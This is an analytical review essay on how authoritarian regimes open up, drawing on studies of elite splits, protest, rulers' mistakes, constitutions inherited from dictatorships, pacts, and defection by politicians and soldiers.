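The strongest regional evidence against the 1986 claim comes from Africa. Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle studied 42 African countries and concluded, in a passage Geddes quotes, that transitions there were "occurring more commonly from below". African rulers resisted political openings for as long as they could. Bratton and van de Walle also found no evidence of pacts.

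Their explanation matches Geddes's account of why a personal ruler's clique stays with him. Apart from a few top leaders who had private investments, its members depended on state or party posts and had no political base of their own.

Geddes found a similar contrast between regions in the timing of protest. In most of Latin America, large protests came late, after a political opening was well under way and opposition had become less dangerous. In a number of African and East European countries, protest was the main reason the old rulers agreed to negotiate. She adds that protest was about equally likely at some stage in the fall of any kind of regime.

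The timing of the African collapses suggests that insiders still mattered. Most of the countries' economies had begun to decline at least ten years before personalist regimes started falling more often in the early 1990s. Geddes thinks rulers survived the first decade of decline because they could still pay their supporters. Then donors and lenders made them cut the spending and economic controls that had paid for loyalty, and many of their allies deserted. On this account, protesters may have started the transitions, but the rulers also fell because they had lost their allies' support.

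So the African evidence counts against the idea that softliners usually begin a transition, but much less against the idea that a ruler needs insiders to survive. In their statistical work, Bratton and van de Walle also examined a slightly different outcome from Geddes. They studied whether a country held a founding election (the first competitive election of a new regime), while she studied whether the old regime fell.

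Geddes also describes splits that did not lead to a transition. Single-party regimes have leadership struggles and succession crises, but most ordinary officials avoid taking sides until they know who has won. Outside Latin America, observers could often identify factions within a regime, but no transition resulted from them. She doesn't count these cases, so her evidence doesn't show how common they are.

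### Transitions with and without pressure from the poor

In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman set out to test a different theory, that democracy results from conflict between rich and poor. They examined every transition between 1980 and 2000 on two widely used lists. One, compiled by other political scientists, classes each country as either a democracy or a dictatorship. The other, Polity, scores countries from −10 to +10, and Haggard and Kaufman treated a score of 6 as the threshold for democracy.

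For each transition, they identified the rulers' decision to give way and asked what had led to it. They coded a case as "distributive conflict" if it met two conditions. First, economically disadvantaged people, or organizations representing them, had mobilized over redistribution in a way that threatened the rulers' hold on office. Second, the growing burden of repressing them appeared to have pushed the rulers into a compromise or out of power. The evidence for this was usually that mobilization came before concessions.

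About 55 percent of the transitions on the yes-or-no list and 58 percent on the Polity list met both conditions. Haggard and Kaufman deliberately gave the theory the benefit of the doubt, and they marked many of these cases as ambiguous. In Niger, for example, the main opposition came from a union of 39,000 civil servants and a student organization, which were fighting an austerity programme. The poor seem to have played little part, and foreign donors were also pressing the government.

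A later version of the data, which Haggard, Kaufman and Teo (2016), in *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change*, extended to 2008, gives similar results.

| | Yes-or-no list | Polity list |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive conflict, 1980–2000 | 36 of 65 (55%) | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| The same, without ambiguous cases | 19 of 65 (29%) | 20 of 57 (35%) |
| Distributive conflict, 1980–2008 | 42 of 79 (53%) | 36 of 73 (49%) |
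| Elite-led, 1980–2008 | 37 of 79 (47%) | 37 of 73 (51%) |

(Haggard and Kaufman's own text puts the Polity share without ambiguous cases at about 31 percent, but the cases they list leave 20 of 57.)

The last row, "elite-led," is a residual category that contains every transition in which the poor did not mobilize, mobilized over something else, or did not seem to affect the rulers' decision. It is therefore not the share of transitions that began with a split. Panama's 1989 transition is in this category because American troops removed the government. Others are there because aid donors demanded elections, or because a united elite expected to keep control under the new rules.

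Haggard and colleagues divided most of the elite-led cases into three types. In 15, rival members of the domestic elite displaced the rulers and then began to liberalize. In 18, the rulers themselves started the transition. In 20, rulers accepted the results of elections or constitutional limits they had already put in place. These figures combine the two lists. On the yes-or-no list alone, displacement cases make up fewer than one in five of the 79 transitions.

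Displacement is a poor measure of the kind of split O'Donnell and Schmitter had in mind, although it is the type that looks most like one. It includes Liberia in 2006 and Sierra Leone in the 1990s, both countries that civil war had divided. It also includes Paraguay in 1989, where General Andrés Rodríguez, the second most powerful man in the regime, overthrew the ageing dictator Alfredo Stroessner. According to Haggard and Kaufman, Rodríguez and his allies in the ruling Colorado Party wanted to prolong one-party rule without Stroessner. Mass protest did not seriously threaten them.

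The distributive category includes several well-known splits, among them Argentina in 1983, Brazil in 1985 and Poland in 1989. Haggard and colleagues credit Argentina's labour movement with deepening the division between hardliners and softliners in the military. In Bangladesh, senior officers withdrew their support from General Hussain Muhammad Ershad in December 1990, in the face of mass protests in the capital. That case also counts as distributive conflict, although the officers' defection may have decided when Ershad fell.

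Haggard and Kaufman's percentages can't show whether transitions begin with splits, because a case can involve both a split and pressure from the poor. They cast doubt, though, on the opposing claim that elites give up power only when the masses force them to. Haggard and Kaufman suggest that elites are more likely to control a transition when the threat from below is weak. If so, an elite-led transition may give outsiders less influence over the new rules.

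Conflict among elites can destroy democracies as well as open up closed political systems. The yes-or-no list records 19 collapses of democracy between 1980 and 2000. Haggard and Kaufman found that conflict over redistribution was not central to 12 of them, some of which were coups by one military faction against the government.

### Rulers' mistakes since 1800

Most explanations of democratization assume that the rulers chose it. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) checked this assumption against every case he could find between 1800 and 2015. Because political scientists disagree about what counts as democratization, he used eight definitions, including a rise of six points on the Polity scale within three years and free elections in which at least half of adult men can vote.

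The definitions gave Treisman 316 episodes. He dropped 46 after finding no actual democratic reform at the time, which left 270. His *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* explains some of the exclusions. Chile limited voting to people who could read, and it qualified in 1909 only because literacy had risen and most adult men could read by about that year. Cuba qualified in the same year because American troops had left.

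Treisman summarized each remaining episode, drawing on more than 2,000 sources in all. He then rated how well each explanation fitted the episode, on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes". His main results count only the top two ratings. Where this section gives a single percentage, it is the average over the eight definitions.

Treisman defines a mistake as an action, or a failure to act, that was worse than another feasible choice, given the real odds at the time. By this definition, rulers make a mistake when they reason perfectly from false information, but not when they take a good gamble and lose, or when they democratize because they expect to win elections and do.

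By this standard, mistakes contributed to 74 percent of democratizations (67 to 85 percent, depending on the definition). Rulers chose democracy deliberately, without a prior mistake, in 23 percent. In the other 3 percent, they lost power before any reform without having made a clear mistake.

Treisman also tested five theories that treat democratization as a deliberate choice, including Llavador and Oxoby's, in which an elite faction admits new voters to beat its rivals. That theory fits about 5 percent of cases. One is Britain's reform of 1884, when William Gladstone's government gave the vote to rural householders. His colleague Joseph Chamberlain expected them to give the Liberals a majority at the next election. Treisman's other examples are also European and date from 1897 to 1919. The theory fits almost none of the democratizations since 1963.

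That figure is low for a mechanism so prominent in the theory of splits, but it covers only part of what softliners might want. Treisman looked for evidence that reformers expected to gain votes, so a softliner who wanted protection from prosecution or help against a rival general would not count. Some of those cases may be among the 16 percent that fit another theory, in which deadlocked groups compromise after a long struggle.

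Treisman identified ten kinds of mistake. The table shows six that bear on splits or on the relations between rulers and outsiders.

| Rulers' mistake | Average share of cases | Range across definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | 19–30% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | 19–27% |
| Repression that provoked more opposition | 22% | 16–29% |
| Alienating or dividing civilian elites | 15% | 12–22% |
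| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10% | 8–12% |
| Choosing a leader who turned out to favour democracy, or defended the regime weakly | 8% | 7–12% |

President Daniel arap Moi of Kenya divided his civilian supporters in 2002 by choosing the untested Uhuru Kenyatta as his party's candidate. The senior politicians he had passed over defected, and the opposition won. Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay angered the army by grooming his son as his successor. He then moved disloyal officers to new posts but left them in command of troops, and they quickly overthrew him.

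We can't simply add the shares for civilian elites and armed forces, because half of the episodes involved at least two mistakes. The combined share would be 26 percent if every ruler who divided the civilian elites also alienated the army, and 41 percent if no ruler did both. So rulers' avoidable conflicts with their own supporters contributed to roughly a quarter to two fifths of democratizations.

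Treisman counted divisions that rulers caused by mistake, which leaves out the ones they could not have avoided. He also counted some officers who wanted a different dictator and had no interest in admitting outsiders. His range is therefore neither the share of transitions that involved a split nor a minimum estimate of it. His figures also don't show which side acted first when protest and elite quarrels grew together.

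Treisman's counts provide a rough test of Przeworski's liberalization game, in which rulers open a regime because they overestimate their ability to control what follows. Treisman classifies this as the concession mistake, which contributed to about one democratization in ten. Przeworski also described rulers who trust a reformer without realizing how far he wants to go. That happened slightly less often, and most democratizations followed neither path.

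The share of democratizations to which mistakes contributed rose from 59 percent before 1927 to 79 percent since 1963. The overall share barely changed when Treisman counted only democracies that lasted (77 percent) or only mistakes made within three years of the change of regime (71 percent).

The ratings depend on one person's judgment, so Treisman had a research assistant code a random sample of 14 episodes, limited, according to his appendix, to cases with sources in English. The assistant didn't see Treisman's summaries or ratings. They both classed the same 12 episodes as democratization by mistake and disagreed about one of the other two. But two people who each put 12 of 14 episodes in the same category at random would agree about three quarters of the time, so this result is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. And because the assistant used the same sources as Treisman,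 the test can't detect bias in his choice of them.

Hindsight is a bigger problem, because once a ruler has lost power, a historian can nearly always think of something else the ruler could have done. Treisman tried to guard against this by requiring that the alternative be feasible and not involve rewriting much earlier history, and he rejected about 7 percent of possible mistakes for failing the second test. Still, he found that only 3 percent of democratizations were unintended and unavoidable, which is so low that his standard for a mistake may be too easy to meet.

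Treisman makes no general causal claim. He studied only episodes that ended in democratization, but many rulers make the same mistakes and stay in power, or lose it to another dictator. We therefore can't estimate from his data how much a given mistake raises the chance of democracy.

### Splits missing from the data

The same limitation applies to any study that begins with transitions and looks back for splits. As an illustration, suppose researchers had records covering a combined 1,000 years of authoritarian rule across many countries. Transitions occurred in 20 of those years, and in 18 of the 20 the rulers had split beforehand. A study of the 20 transitions would find splits in 90 percent of them. To tell whether transitions are more likely after a split, researchers would also need to know how often rulers split in the other 980 years.

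| | If splits are uncommon in other years | If splits are common in other years |
|---|---|---|
| Years with a split but no transition | 196 | 882 |
| Chance of a transition in a year with a split | 18 in 214 (8.4%) | 18 in 900 (2%) |
| Chance of a transition in a year without one | 2 in 786 (0.25%) | 2 in 100 (2%) |

In the first column, a transition is more than 30 times as likely in a year with a split as in a year without one, while in the second it is equally likely in either. A researcher who looked only at the 20 transitions could not tell the two columns apart.

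Geddes found this kind of bias in research on pacts. Most observers know only about the pacts that lasted. In 1971, Honduran politicians explicitly modelled a pact on a successful one in Colombia, and many people expected it to guarantee democracy. A coup overthrew the new government the next year, and scholars have almost never studied the pact.

This objection has a good answer, at least for the original claim. O'Donnell and Schmitter wrote that no transition begins without a division among the rulers. Researchers can test that by looking only at transitions, because a single one that began while the rulers were united would refute it. Haggard and Kaufman defend their own method in a similar way. They wanted to know whether a theory's mechanism was present in the cases it was supposed to explain, so they had to choose cases by their outcome.

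The reply doesn't help outsiders judge what to expect from a split that has just occurred. They need to know what share of splits lead to an opening, and they can't work that out from a list of transitions. If ruling groups are nearly always divided over something, every transition could follow a split and a split would still be no use in predicting one.

Another objection is that softliners are hard to identify in advance. If the label goes to whoever ended up opening the regime, softliners will be behind every opening by definition. Even the rulers' own colleagues have often been unable to tell who the softliners were. B. J. Habibie, whom Indonesia's President Suharto picked as his successor, had shown no particular fondness for liberal democracy before he took office in 1998, but his reforms then undermined the ruling party and the generals. Franco's supporters had also seen little reason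 to worry about Suárez.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using only what people said and did before anyone knew the result. By that test, Chile's General Leigh was a softliner in 1978 even though he failed. But researchers who know the outcome may find it hard to ignore. Treisman's assistant couldn't see his ratings but knew that every episode had ended in democratization.

The words "direct or indirect" are harder to deal with, because they allow almost any earlier quarrel to count as a cause. Haggard and Kaufman faced a similar difficulty with the theory they were testing, since the poor could be called a potential threat to the rulers in virtually every country. They counted potential threats only where people had recently mobilized on a large scale for democratic reforms, because they thought any case could otherwise be made to fit.

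A similar rule would make the claim about splits easier to test, because evidence could then show it to be wrong. Researchers might, for instance, count a split only if it became visible within the three years before the opening and before large protests began. On Haggard and colleagues' account, Bangladesh would then count against the claim, because the officers abandoned Ershad only after the protests had spread. Argentina would be hard to classify, because strikes and quarrels among the officers made each other worse. Any such rule would also exclude some slow but real effects of earlier splits.

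A study that began from splits would apply a rule like this to every authoritarian regime, including those that never opened. Researchers could start with removals of leaders by their own colleagues, which are practical to study because they are public and have dates. They could then add dismissals of senior ministers and commanders, resignations in protest, and failed coups. They would have to record all these events before checking what happened next. Then they could compare how often outsiders gained a share in decisions within a few years of a split with how often they did so without one.

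## What outsiders receive when part of the elite lets them in

The number of openings doesn't measure how much outsiders gained from them. People may gain the right to vote while the army can veto laws, the old rulers have appointed some of the senators, or the party they wanted to vote for is still illegal.

### Constitutions that old rulers leave behind

Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), argue that most new democracies start with restrictions like these because the outgoing rulers wrote the constitution. Dictatorship is risky even for people near the top, since a dictator may seize the property of rich families, and his allies may jail or kill him. Some insiders would therefore be safer in a democracy if they can choose its rules.

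Who writes the new constitution depends on how strong the old elites are when the regime ends. If they are strong, they impose one before the first free election, which produces what Albertus and Menaldo call an elite-biased democracy. If they are weak, ordinary citizens and rival economic groups write it, which produces a popular democracy.

Albertus and Menaldo count 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66 percent), the new democracy inherited a constitution from the dictatorship. The share was about 55 percent before 1950 and 70 percent afterwards. They count only constitutions that a dictatorship both drafted and adopted. This excludes Portugal's 1976 constitution, even though it let a military council act as a constitutional court.

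The table gives the most common protective devices in these 80 constitutions.

| Device | How it can protect the old elite | Constitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on left-wing parties, directly or through a constitutional court | Keeps supporters of redistribution out of office | 56 |
| Proportional representation, including mixed systems | Keeps a losing party in parliament | 48 |
| Second legislative chamber | Can delay or block laws | 43 |
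| Explicit property rights | Makes it harder to take back land or firms | At least 42 |
| No retroactive punishment | Shields officials from prosecution | At least 38 |
| Federalism | Lets regional elites set their own policies | 16 |

Other devices are more blatant. Until 2010, Turkey's 1982 constitution barred any criminal, financial or legal claim over the ruling generals' decisions. Brazil's military government split a conservative state in two, which gave its supporters more seats. Myanmar's army reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for itself, exactly enough to block constitutional amendments. Chile's constitution provided for appointed senators, and its electoral system gave conservatives about half the seats in most districts if they won more than a third of the vote.

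Many of the devices in the table also exist in democracies that no dictator designed. Proportional representation helps small parties in general, and a ban on retroactive punishment protects dissidents as well as torturers. Albertus and Menaldo list Ecuador's ban on retroactive punishment, adopted in 1984, as a popular reform. They accept that some inherited constitutions, such as Poland's and Romania's, were not heavily biased. We therefore need to look at what governments did under these constitutions.

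### How much less outsiders get

Albertus and Menaldo compare changes within countries over time, allowing for differences in income, growth, population and several other factors. The spending and tax figures below are in percentage points of national income. Those for the vote are in percentage points of the adult population and cover a longer period.

| Measure | Popular democracy compared with dictatorship | Elite-biased democracy compared with dictatorship | Elite-biased compared with popular democracy |
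|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | +0.88 | −0.90 | −1.78 |
| Social spending | +0.28 | −0.23 | −0.51 |
| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains | +0.22 | −0.36 | −0.58 |
| Adults with the right to vote | +7.0 | +3.5 | −3.6 |

In a country with an average income of 20,000 dollars, the gap in social spending between the two kinds of democracy would be about 100 dollars per person a year, which is modest but adds up over decades. The gap in voting rights comes mostly from earlier periods, since nearly all democracies now let almost every adult vote.

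The last column is more reliable than the middle one. When Albertus and Menaldo also control for the type of dictatorship that came before, elite-biased democracies still spend and tax less than popular ones, but their government spending is about 3.4 points higher than under dictatorship. Their differences from dictatorships in social spending and taxes are too uncertain to interpret. So these data give little support to the idea that old elites lose less to redistribution under their own constitution than they did under the dictator.

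It is also hard to separate the effect of the constitution from the effect of the elite that imposed it. An elite strong enough to write the rules has probably also kept its land, newspapers and friends in the army, and could use them to hold down taxes under any constitution. Albertus and Menaldo control for some of this, such as the number of parties under the old regime, but can't control for all of it.

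Albertus and Menaldo find that elite-biased democracies score highly on checks on the executive, which matter for re-inclusion. Outsiders may get less from such a government, but its leader may also find it harder to rule alone.

These comparisons sort democracies by who wrote the constitution, not by whether elites or mass protest brought down the old regime. Haggard and Kaufman's earlier study classed Argentina in 1983, Brazil in 1985 and Poland in 1989 as cases of pressure from the poor, yet only Brazil and Poland began with inherited constitutions. The 1.78-point gap in government spending is therefore not an estimate of what people gain by mobilizing.

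Any comparison of the quality of democracy by path also depends on what counts as a democracy. *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016) reports that 21 of the 65 transitions on the yes-or-no list had Polity scores below 6. Haggard and Kaufman consider these at best transitions to competitive authoritarianism, in which rulers hold elections but tilt them in their own favour. Albertus and Menaldo use the same list for the years since the Second World War, so some of the democracies in their comparison may barely have admitted outsiders.

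Outsiders may also face a trade-off between how much they get and how long it lasts. In Geddes's data, military regimes led to stable democracy more often than personal dictatorships did. If officers who negotiate their exit tend to demand protection for their privileges, the openings most likely to last may also give outsiders less.

### How long the privileges last

Albertus and Menaldo find that new democracies rarely undo these bargains. Of the 80 inherited constitutions, democratic governments replaced or suspended 26. Twelve had at least one major amendment that reduced the elite's advantages, and 36 were never amended under democracy. They argue that major reforms typically come after the old regime's leading figures have died, when their successors find it harder to act together.

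Sweden and Chile fit this account fairly well. Sweden became a democracy in 1911 and soon extended the vote, but it did not replace its old constitution until 1974. Chile abolished its appointed senators in 2005, fifteen years after Pinochet left the presidency. He was still alive, but he was 89 and no longer commanded the army.

By Albertus and Menaldo's dates, 21 of the 26 constitutions that did not survive ended within five years of the transition, nine of them within about a year. The first popular amendments took longer, with a median of between seven and eight years. Old rulers who had just lost power may have been too weak to defend their constitution, but those who kept it through the first few years could often keep it for much longer.

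Some replacements did not help outsiders. France's new constitution of 1875 added an indirectly elected senate, and Uruguay suspended its constitution in 1933. The 36 constitutions without amendments are also not all evidence of lasting privilege. They include the constitution of Argentina's 1973 democracy, which fell to a coup three years later.

### The dispute over pacts

The main argument for a pact is that people who expect prison or exile will fight to stay in power. A promise of safety gives hardliners less to fear and helps softliners win over colleagues. O'Donnell and Schmitter accepted that pacts are undemocratic, since a few leaders make them in private, but thought pacts could still move a country toward democracy.

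Albertus and Menaldo found some evidence that the promises work. They examined 113 dictators who were the last to rule before a transition, of whom 19 suffered exile, imprisonment or death within a year of leaving office. They estimate that a democracy with an inherited constitution was 25 percent less likely to punish the dictator. Even a convicted dictator may avoid lasting punishment. A South Korean court sentenced the former military ruler Chun Doo-hwan to death in 1996, but his sentence was commuted the next year, and two decades later he was living in a mansion in Seoul. All this suggests that a dictator could reasonably have felt safe leaving office, though it doesn't prove that any left for that reason.

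Tunisia shows how a lenient settlement can give former insiders a stake in elections. After President Ben Ali fled in 2011, a veteran of the old regime, Beji Caid Essebsi, oversaw the rules for a constitutional assembly. Proportional representation and a supermajority requirement kept opponents from banning the old ruling party's politicians. Many of them joined Essebsi's new party, and he won the presidency in 2014. The arrangement lasted until 2021, when another elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament and began to rule by decree.

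Critics of pacts point to the people who had no part in the negotiations. In Colombia, the Liberals and Conservatives ended a dictatorship and a civil war by agreeing in 1958 to take turns in the presidency and divide public offices equally. This stopped the two parties from fighting each other but shut everyone else out. The country kept the bans on electoral competition until 1968 and the underlying constitution until 1991. Meanwhile, several guerrilla movements formed outside the agreement.

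South Africa's 1994 settlement excluded fewer people from politics but protected much property. According to Albertus and Menaldo, the outgoing National Party kept a place in the cabinet for a transitional period, white minorities gained a veto over some local policies, and a sunset clause protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. More than two decades later, black South Africans earned on average a sixth of what white South Africans earned, and inequality was higher than at the end of apartheid.

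Albertus and Menaldo blame the settlement for much of this, but the African National Congress governed throughout and could have made different choices. The power-sharing rules were due to expire in 1999, which suggests that a pact can reassure the old rulers without protecting them forever, though the protection of property had no end date. We also don't know what would have happened without the settlement, and a longer, bloodier conflict was a real possibility.

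The sociologists John Higley and Michael Burton argued in 1989 that democracy lasts only if a country's main elite factions stop treating politics as war. Usually, each faction fears that its rivals will use office to destroy it, so even a free election only pauses their conflict. In an elite settlement, leaders of the warring factions settle the issues that divide them most through quick, mostly private negotiations. Higley and Burton's examples include England in 1688–89, and Colombia and Venezuela in the late 1950s. By their argument, an opening in which softliners merely defeat hardliners is unlikely to last, because the hardliners haven't agreed to anything.

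It is hard to tell whether elites have really settled their quarrel before seeing whether democracy survives. Venezuela's settlement looked successful for about three decades, but army officers attempted two coups in 1992, and the party system later collapsed. Democracies may also last for other reasons. Haggard and Kaufman cite a finding from 2000 that no democracy had yet fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. They also cite Svolik's finding that past military coups make a democracy less likely to become secure. But some poor democracies, such as Ghana and Mongolia, have lasted much longer than expected for their income, so relations among elites could still matter.

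### What keeps the old rulers to the bargain

Softliners need outsiders most while the hardliners are still dangerous. Once the hardliners have gone, the softliners may be tempted to push their new partners out again. Suppose that sharing power is worth 6 to the softliners, a successful expulsion is worth 10, and a failed one costs them 10. Expulsion then pays only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. While they still need help against the hardliners, that chance might be 50 percent, so they keep their word. If they later control all the security forces and it rises to 90 percent, expulsion is worth 8 and the bargain is no longer safe. Outsiders who can still organize a general strike might bring it down to 70 percent, and sharing would again be the better choice. (These numbers are illustrative.)

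Most of the safeguards that Albertus and Menaldo describe protect the old elite from the new voters. Supermajority rules make amendments difficult. A government that ignores one part of the constitution may weaken its own legal authority. If elected politicians break an explicit guarantee to the army, officers all see the violation at once, which makes it easier for them to organize a coup, and the threat of a coup may be enough to prevent the violation.

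The same threat leaves outsiders exposed. In Myanmar, Aung San Suu Kyi's party won the 2015 election, but the army's bloc in parliament stopped her from removing the clause that barred her from the presidency, so her party created a new office for her. It won again in 2020, and in February 2021 the army seized power and arrested her. The army had its veto and reserved seats throughout, but these generous guarantees did not keep it from breaking the bargain.

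Where bargains lasted, the old rulers usually stood to lose something by breaking them. In Poland, they risked more strikes. Those strikes would have worked only because the rulers needed the strikers' labour, and advanced AI could change that. In parts of East Asia and Africa, ruling parties opened the system because they expected to win fair elections. A party that can win has less reason to abolish voting, though this protection is weaker if the party comes to expect defeat.

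A more direct protection is to take away the elite's means of expelling outsiders. El Salvador increased civilian control over its army in 1992, when a peace agreement ended a civil war neither side could win. Panama abolished its standing army by constitutional amendment in 1994, but American troops had already broken that army's power in 1989. In both countries, the pressure came from armed people outside the ruling group. Softliners who open a regime themselves usually leave the army intact because they rely on it to control the hardliners. Outsiders are most likely to win a say over who commands it if they demand one while the softliners still need their help.

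## Studies of who defects from a ruling group, and what digital surveillance changes

A politician who leaves a ruling party usually risks a career, while a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd may risk prison or execution. Researchers have mostly studied these kinds of defection separately. The evidence about which individuals defect is better for politicians, while the evidence about what happens to the regime when they do is better for soldiers and police.

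### Politicians who leave the ruling party

In 1987 Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former state governor, broke with the party that had ruled Mexico since 1929. He ran for president the next year, during a debt crisis, and officially won about 31 percent of the vote, far more than any earlier challenger to the party.

Reuter and Gandhi (2010), in *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties*, tested whether a bad economy makes insiders more likely to defect from a hegemonic party, which dominates an undemocratic regime but still faces other parties in elections. They found that defections became more likely as income declined. They argue that a failing economy gives ambitious insiders an issue on which they can win votes against the incumbents.

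Geddes instead attributed the African collapses of the 1990s to rulers' inability to keep paying their supporters. Both mechanisms would produce more defections in bad times, but with different consequences for outsiders. An insider who leaves to win an election needs outsiders' votes and may have to offer them something in return, while one who leaves because the money has stopped may just look for another patron. Reuter and Gandhi's explanation also applies only where a defector can stand for election, so it is a poor guide to juntas and to one-party states without opposition candidates.

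Reuter and Szakonyi (2019), in *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, studied individual defections using data on 4,291 candidates of Russia's ruling party. They expected insiders to leave when less sure that the regime would keep providing spoils, such as offices and business favours. Defection was more common where the regime shared power with the opposition, limited access to spoils or lacked formal institutions. Candidates were most likely to leave if they had personal followings or business connections, which let them pursue a political career without the regime's help.

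Cárdenas fits this description because he was the son of a revered president and had a following that did not depend on the party.

Something similar seems to hold among ordinary voters. As support for Russia's ruling party fell between 2008 and 2012, the voters who abandoned it early tended to be less socially vulnerable than those who stayed, and enthusiasm for democracy had little to do with who left.

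In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel studied who carries out repression for a dictatorship. They compared the Argentine army officers who joined the secret police with the other officers who served between 1975 and 1983. Officers who had done badly early in their careers, and who faced being denied promotion or discharged, were more likely to join. They did not measure defection, but their result suggests that rulers can recruit people with poor alternatives to carry out repression.

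So the evidence supports the idea that insiders with their own resources leave more readily, but Russian candidates are far from the inner circle. Running for another party in Russia also doesn't necessarily mean opposing the regime, since several permitted parties cooperate with the Kremlin. And people with businesses and followings may be more ambitious to begin with, in which case their resources explain only part of the difference.

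The finding about shared power matters more for the claim that openings begin with splits. Reuter and Szakonyi argue that co-opting the opposition reduces the outside threat but leaves insiders disgruntled, because less is left for them. An opening can therefore cause a split instead of following from one. Insiders who leave for this reason are angry that the regime let others in, so they are unlikely to become softliners.

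### Soldiers and police

The best-known evidence on enforcers comes from research on mass campaigns. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. The paper attributed part of this difference to defections by soldiers, police and civil servants.

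They gave several reasons why enforcers would be more likely to defect to an unarmed movement. Soldiers are more likely to hesitate to shoot demonstrators than rebels, because the political and personal consequences are worse. A violent crackdown may also turn the regime's own supporters against it. Surrendering to an armed group is dangerous, because the rebels may kill or torture defectors and the regime may punish those it catches. An unarmed movement is much less of a threat to defectors' lives.

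According to E-International Relations' review of Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, defections by the security forces increase a campaign's probability of success by 60 percent. If that is a relative increase, a campaign with a 30 percent chance of success would rise to 48 percent. If it means 60 percentage points, the same campaign would rise to 90 percent. The figure may also have changed, since the book's website lists an erratum from 2026.

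Even an exact figure would not establish that defections cause success, because soldiers may defect when they can see that a campaign is going to win. In the following illustration, strong campaigns succeed 80 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent, whether or not soldiers defect, but soldiers defect more often when the campaign is strong.

| | Strong campaigns | Weak campaigns | All campaigns |
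|---|---|---|---|
| With defections | 24 of 30 succeed | 1 of 5 succeeds | 25 of 35 succeed (71%) |
| Without defections | 16 of 20 succeed | 9 of 45 succeed | 25 of 65 succeed (38%) |

A researcher who saw only the last column would find that campaigns with defections succeeded nearly twice as often as those without. That comparison probably overstates the effect of defections, though real defections surely have some effect, since a regime can't clear a square without people willing to do it.

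Later work has also questioned whether nonviolence produces defections in general. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) describes the earlier evidence as limited and mixed, partly because researchers had grouped very different acts together. It found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to cause large-scale shifts in loyalty. In Dahl's earlier draft, nonviolence had no effect on measures of defection that ignored how large the defection was.

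The kind of disloyalty also differed. During nonviolent campaigns, members of the security forces were more likely to shirk, criticize the regime, voice support for the protesters or stop backing the government. Desertion and side-switching were more common during violent campaigns. This makes sense because a deserter needs somewhere to go, which rebel territory may provide, and an armed movement can use a defecting soldier's training. A police officer can help a peaceful march by not trying to stop it.

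The results therefore depend on how a study defines defection. Peace Science Digest, which summarizes academic research on conflict, describes a study that counted a defection only when part of the security forces switched sides and openly supported the campaign. Based on Dahl and colleagues' findings, that rule would miss much of the disloyalty that unarmed protest produces.

Rulers divide their armed forces for two reasons. They may create rival units so that none can carry out a coup alone, or set up specialized units for jobs such as border defence and riot control. Peace Science Digest reports that, in the same study, more specialized forces were less likely to defect, whether the campaign was violent or not. The link that earlier research had found between divided forces and defection held only for rival units. Specialized forces tend to be more satisfied and effective, and soldiers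 who think the regime will win have less reason to join its opponents.

Measures against coups may thus make a ruler more vulnerable to an uprising. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect in regimes that had used a broad set of such measures, which may explain why some apparently stable regimes collapse quickly. Neu (2018) suggests that officers defect partly for professional reasons. Dictators promote officers for loyalty and set up new forces to counter the army, which makes the army worse at providing security. Officers resent this, and a mass campaign gives them an opportunity to act. Rulers also alienated the army more often than any other group in Treisman's counts of democratization by mistake.

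Outsiders can't count on a disloyal army to help them. Neu (2021) distinguishes defections from coups, which typically end in military rule and repression. The two can be hard to tell apart while they are happening. Chenoweth recounts in openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* that by February 2013 some senior Egyptian officers were privately asking liberal opposition groups whether they would approve if the army removed President Mohamed Morsi. The army removed him that July, after enormous protests. Chenoweth regards this as closer to a coup with popular backing than to a defection induced by protesters.

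Chenoweth uses "full defection" to mean that an entire institution, such as the army, openly withdraws its cooperation and tries to replace the ruler. This may be the quickest way to end a regime, but it leaves the army in a strong position afterwards. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* argues that an army with a long history in politics will protect its own interests whoever takes power, and that the more it takes part in a transition, the more the new system will reflect its preferences. Police who only shirk their duties are less likely to bring down a regime, but they also have less claim to govern afterwards.

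### Experiments on resisting a ruler

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of soldiers joining the side they expect to win, because the experimenter decides who faces which situation. The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui reported one in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (2007). Each group had a leader and two other players. The leader could take money from one of them, both or neither. The two players then decided separately whether to pay to challenge the leader, and the challenge succeeded only if both did. If the leader had taken money from only one of them, the other had no selfish reason to help.

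When the two players could not communicate, leaders left both alone 7 percent of the time. When they could message each other about whether they planned to resist, the share rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they did so before or after the leader chose. The messages were not binding, so purely selfish players should have ignored them.

Cason and Mui also varied whether the leader could see the players' messages. Players wrote different things when they knew the leader was reading, and leaders used the messages to choose whom to take from. This is probably the closest thing to a test of how surveillance affects resistance to a ruler, although the players were trying to protect their own money from the leader and weren't planning to replace them.

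A field experiment in Hong Kong casts some doubt on the idea that people always become more willing to act when they expect others to. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students whether they planned to join an upcoming march against the government and how many others they thought would go. A day before the march, the researchers truthfully told some of the students what others were planning. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march.

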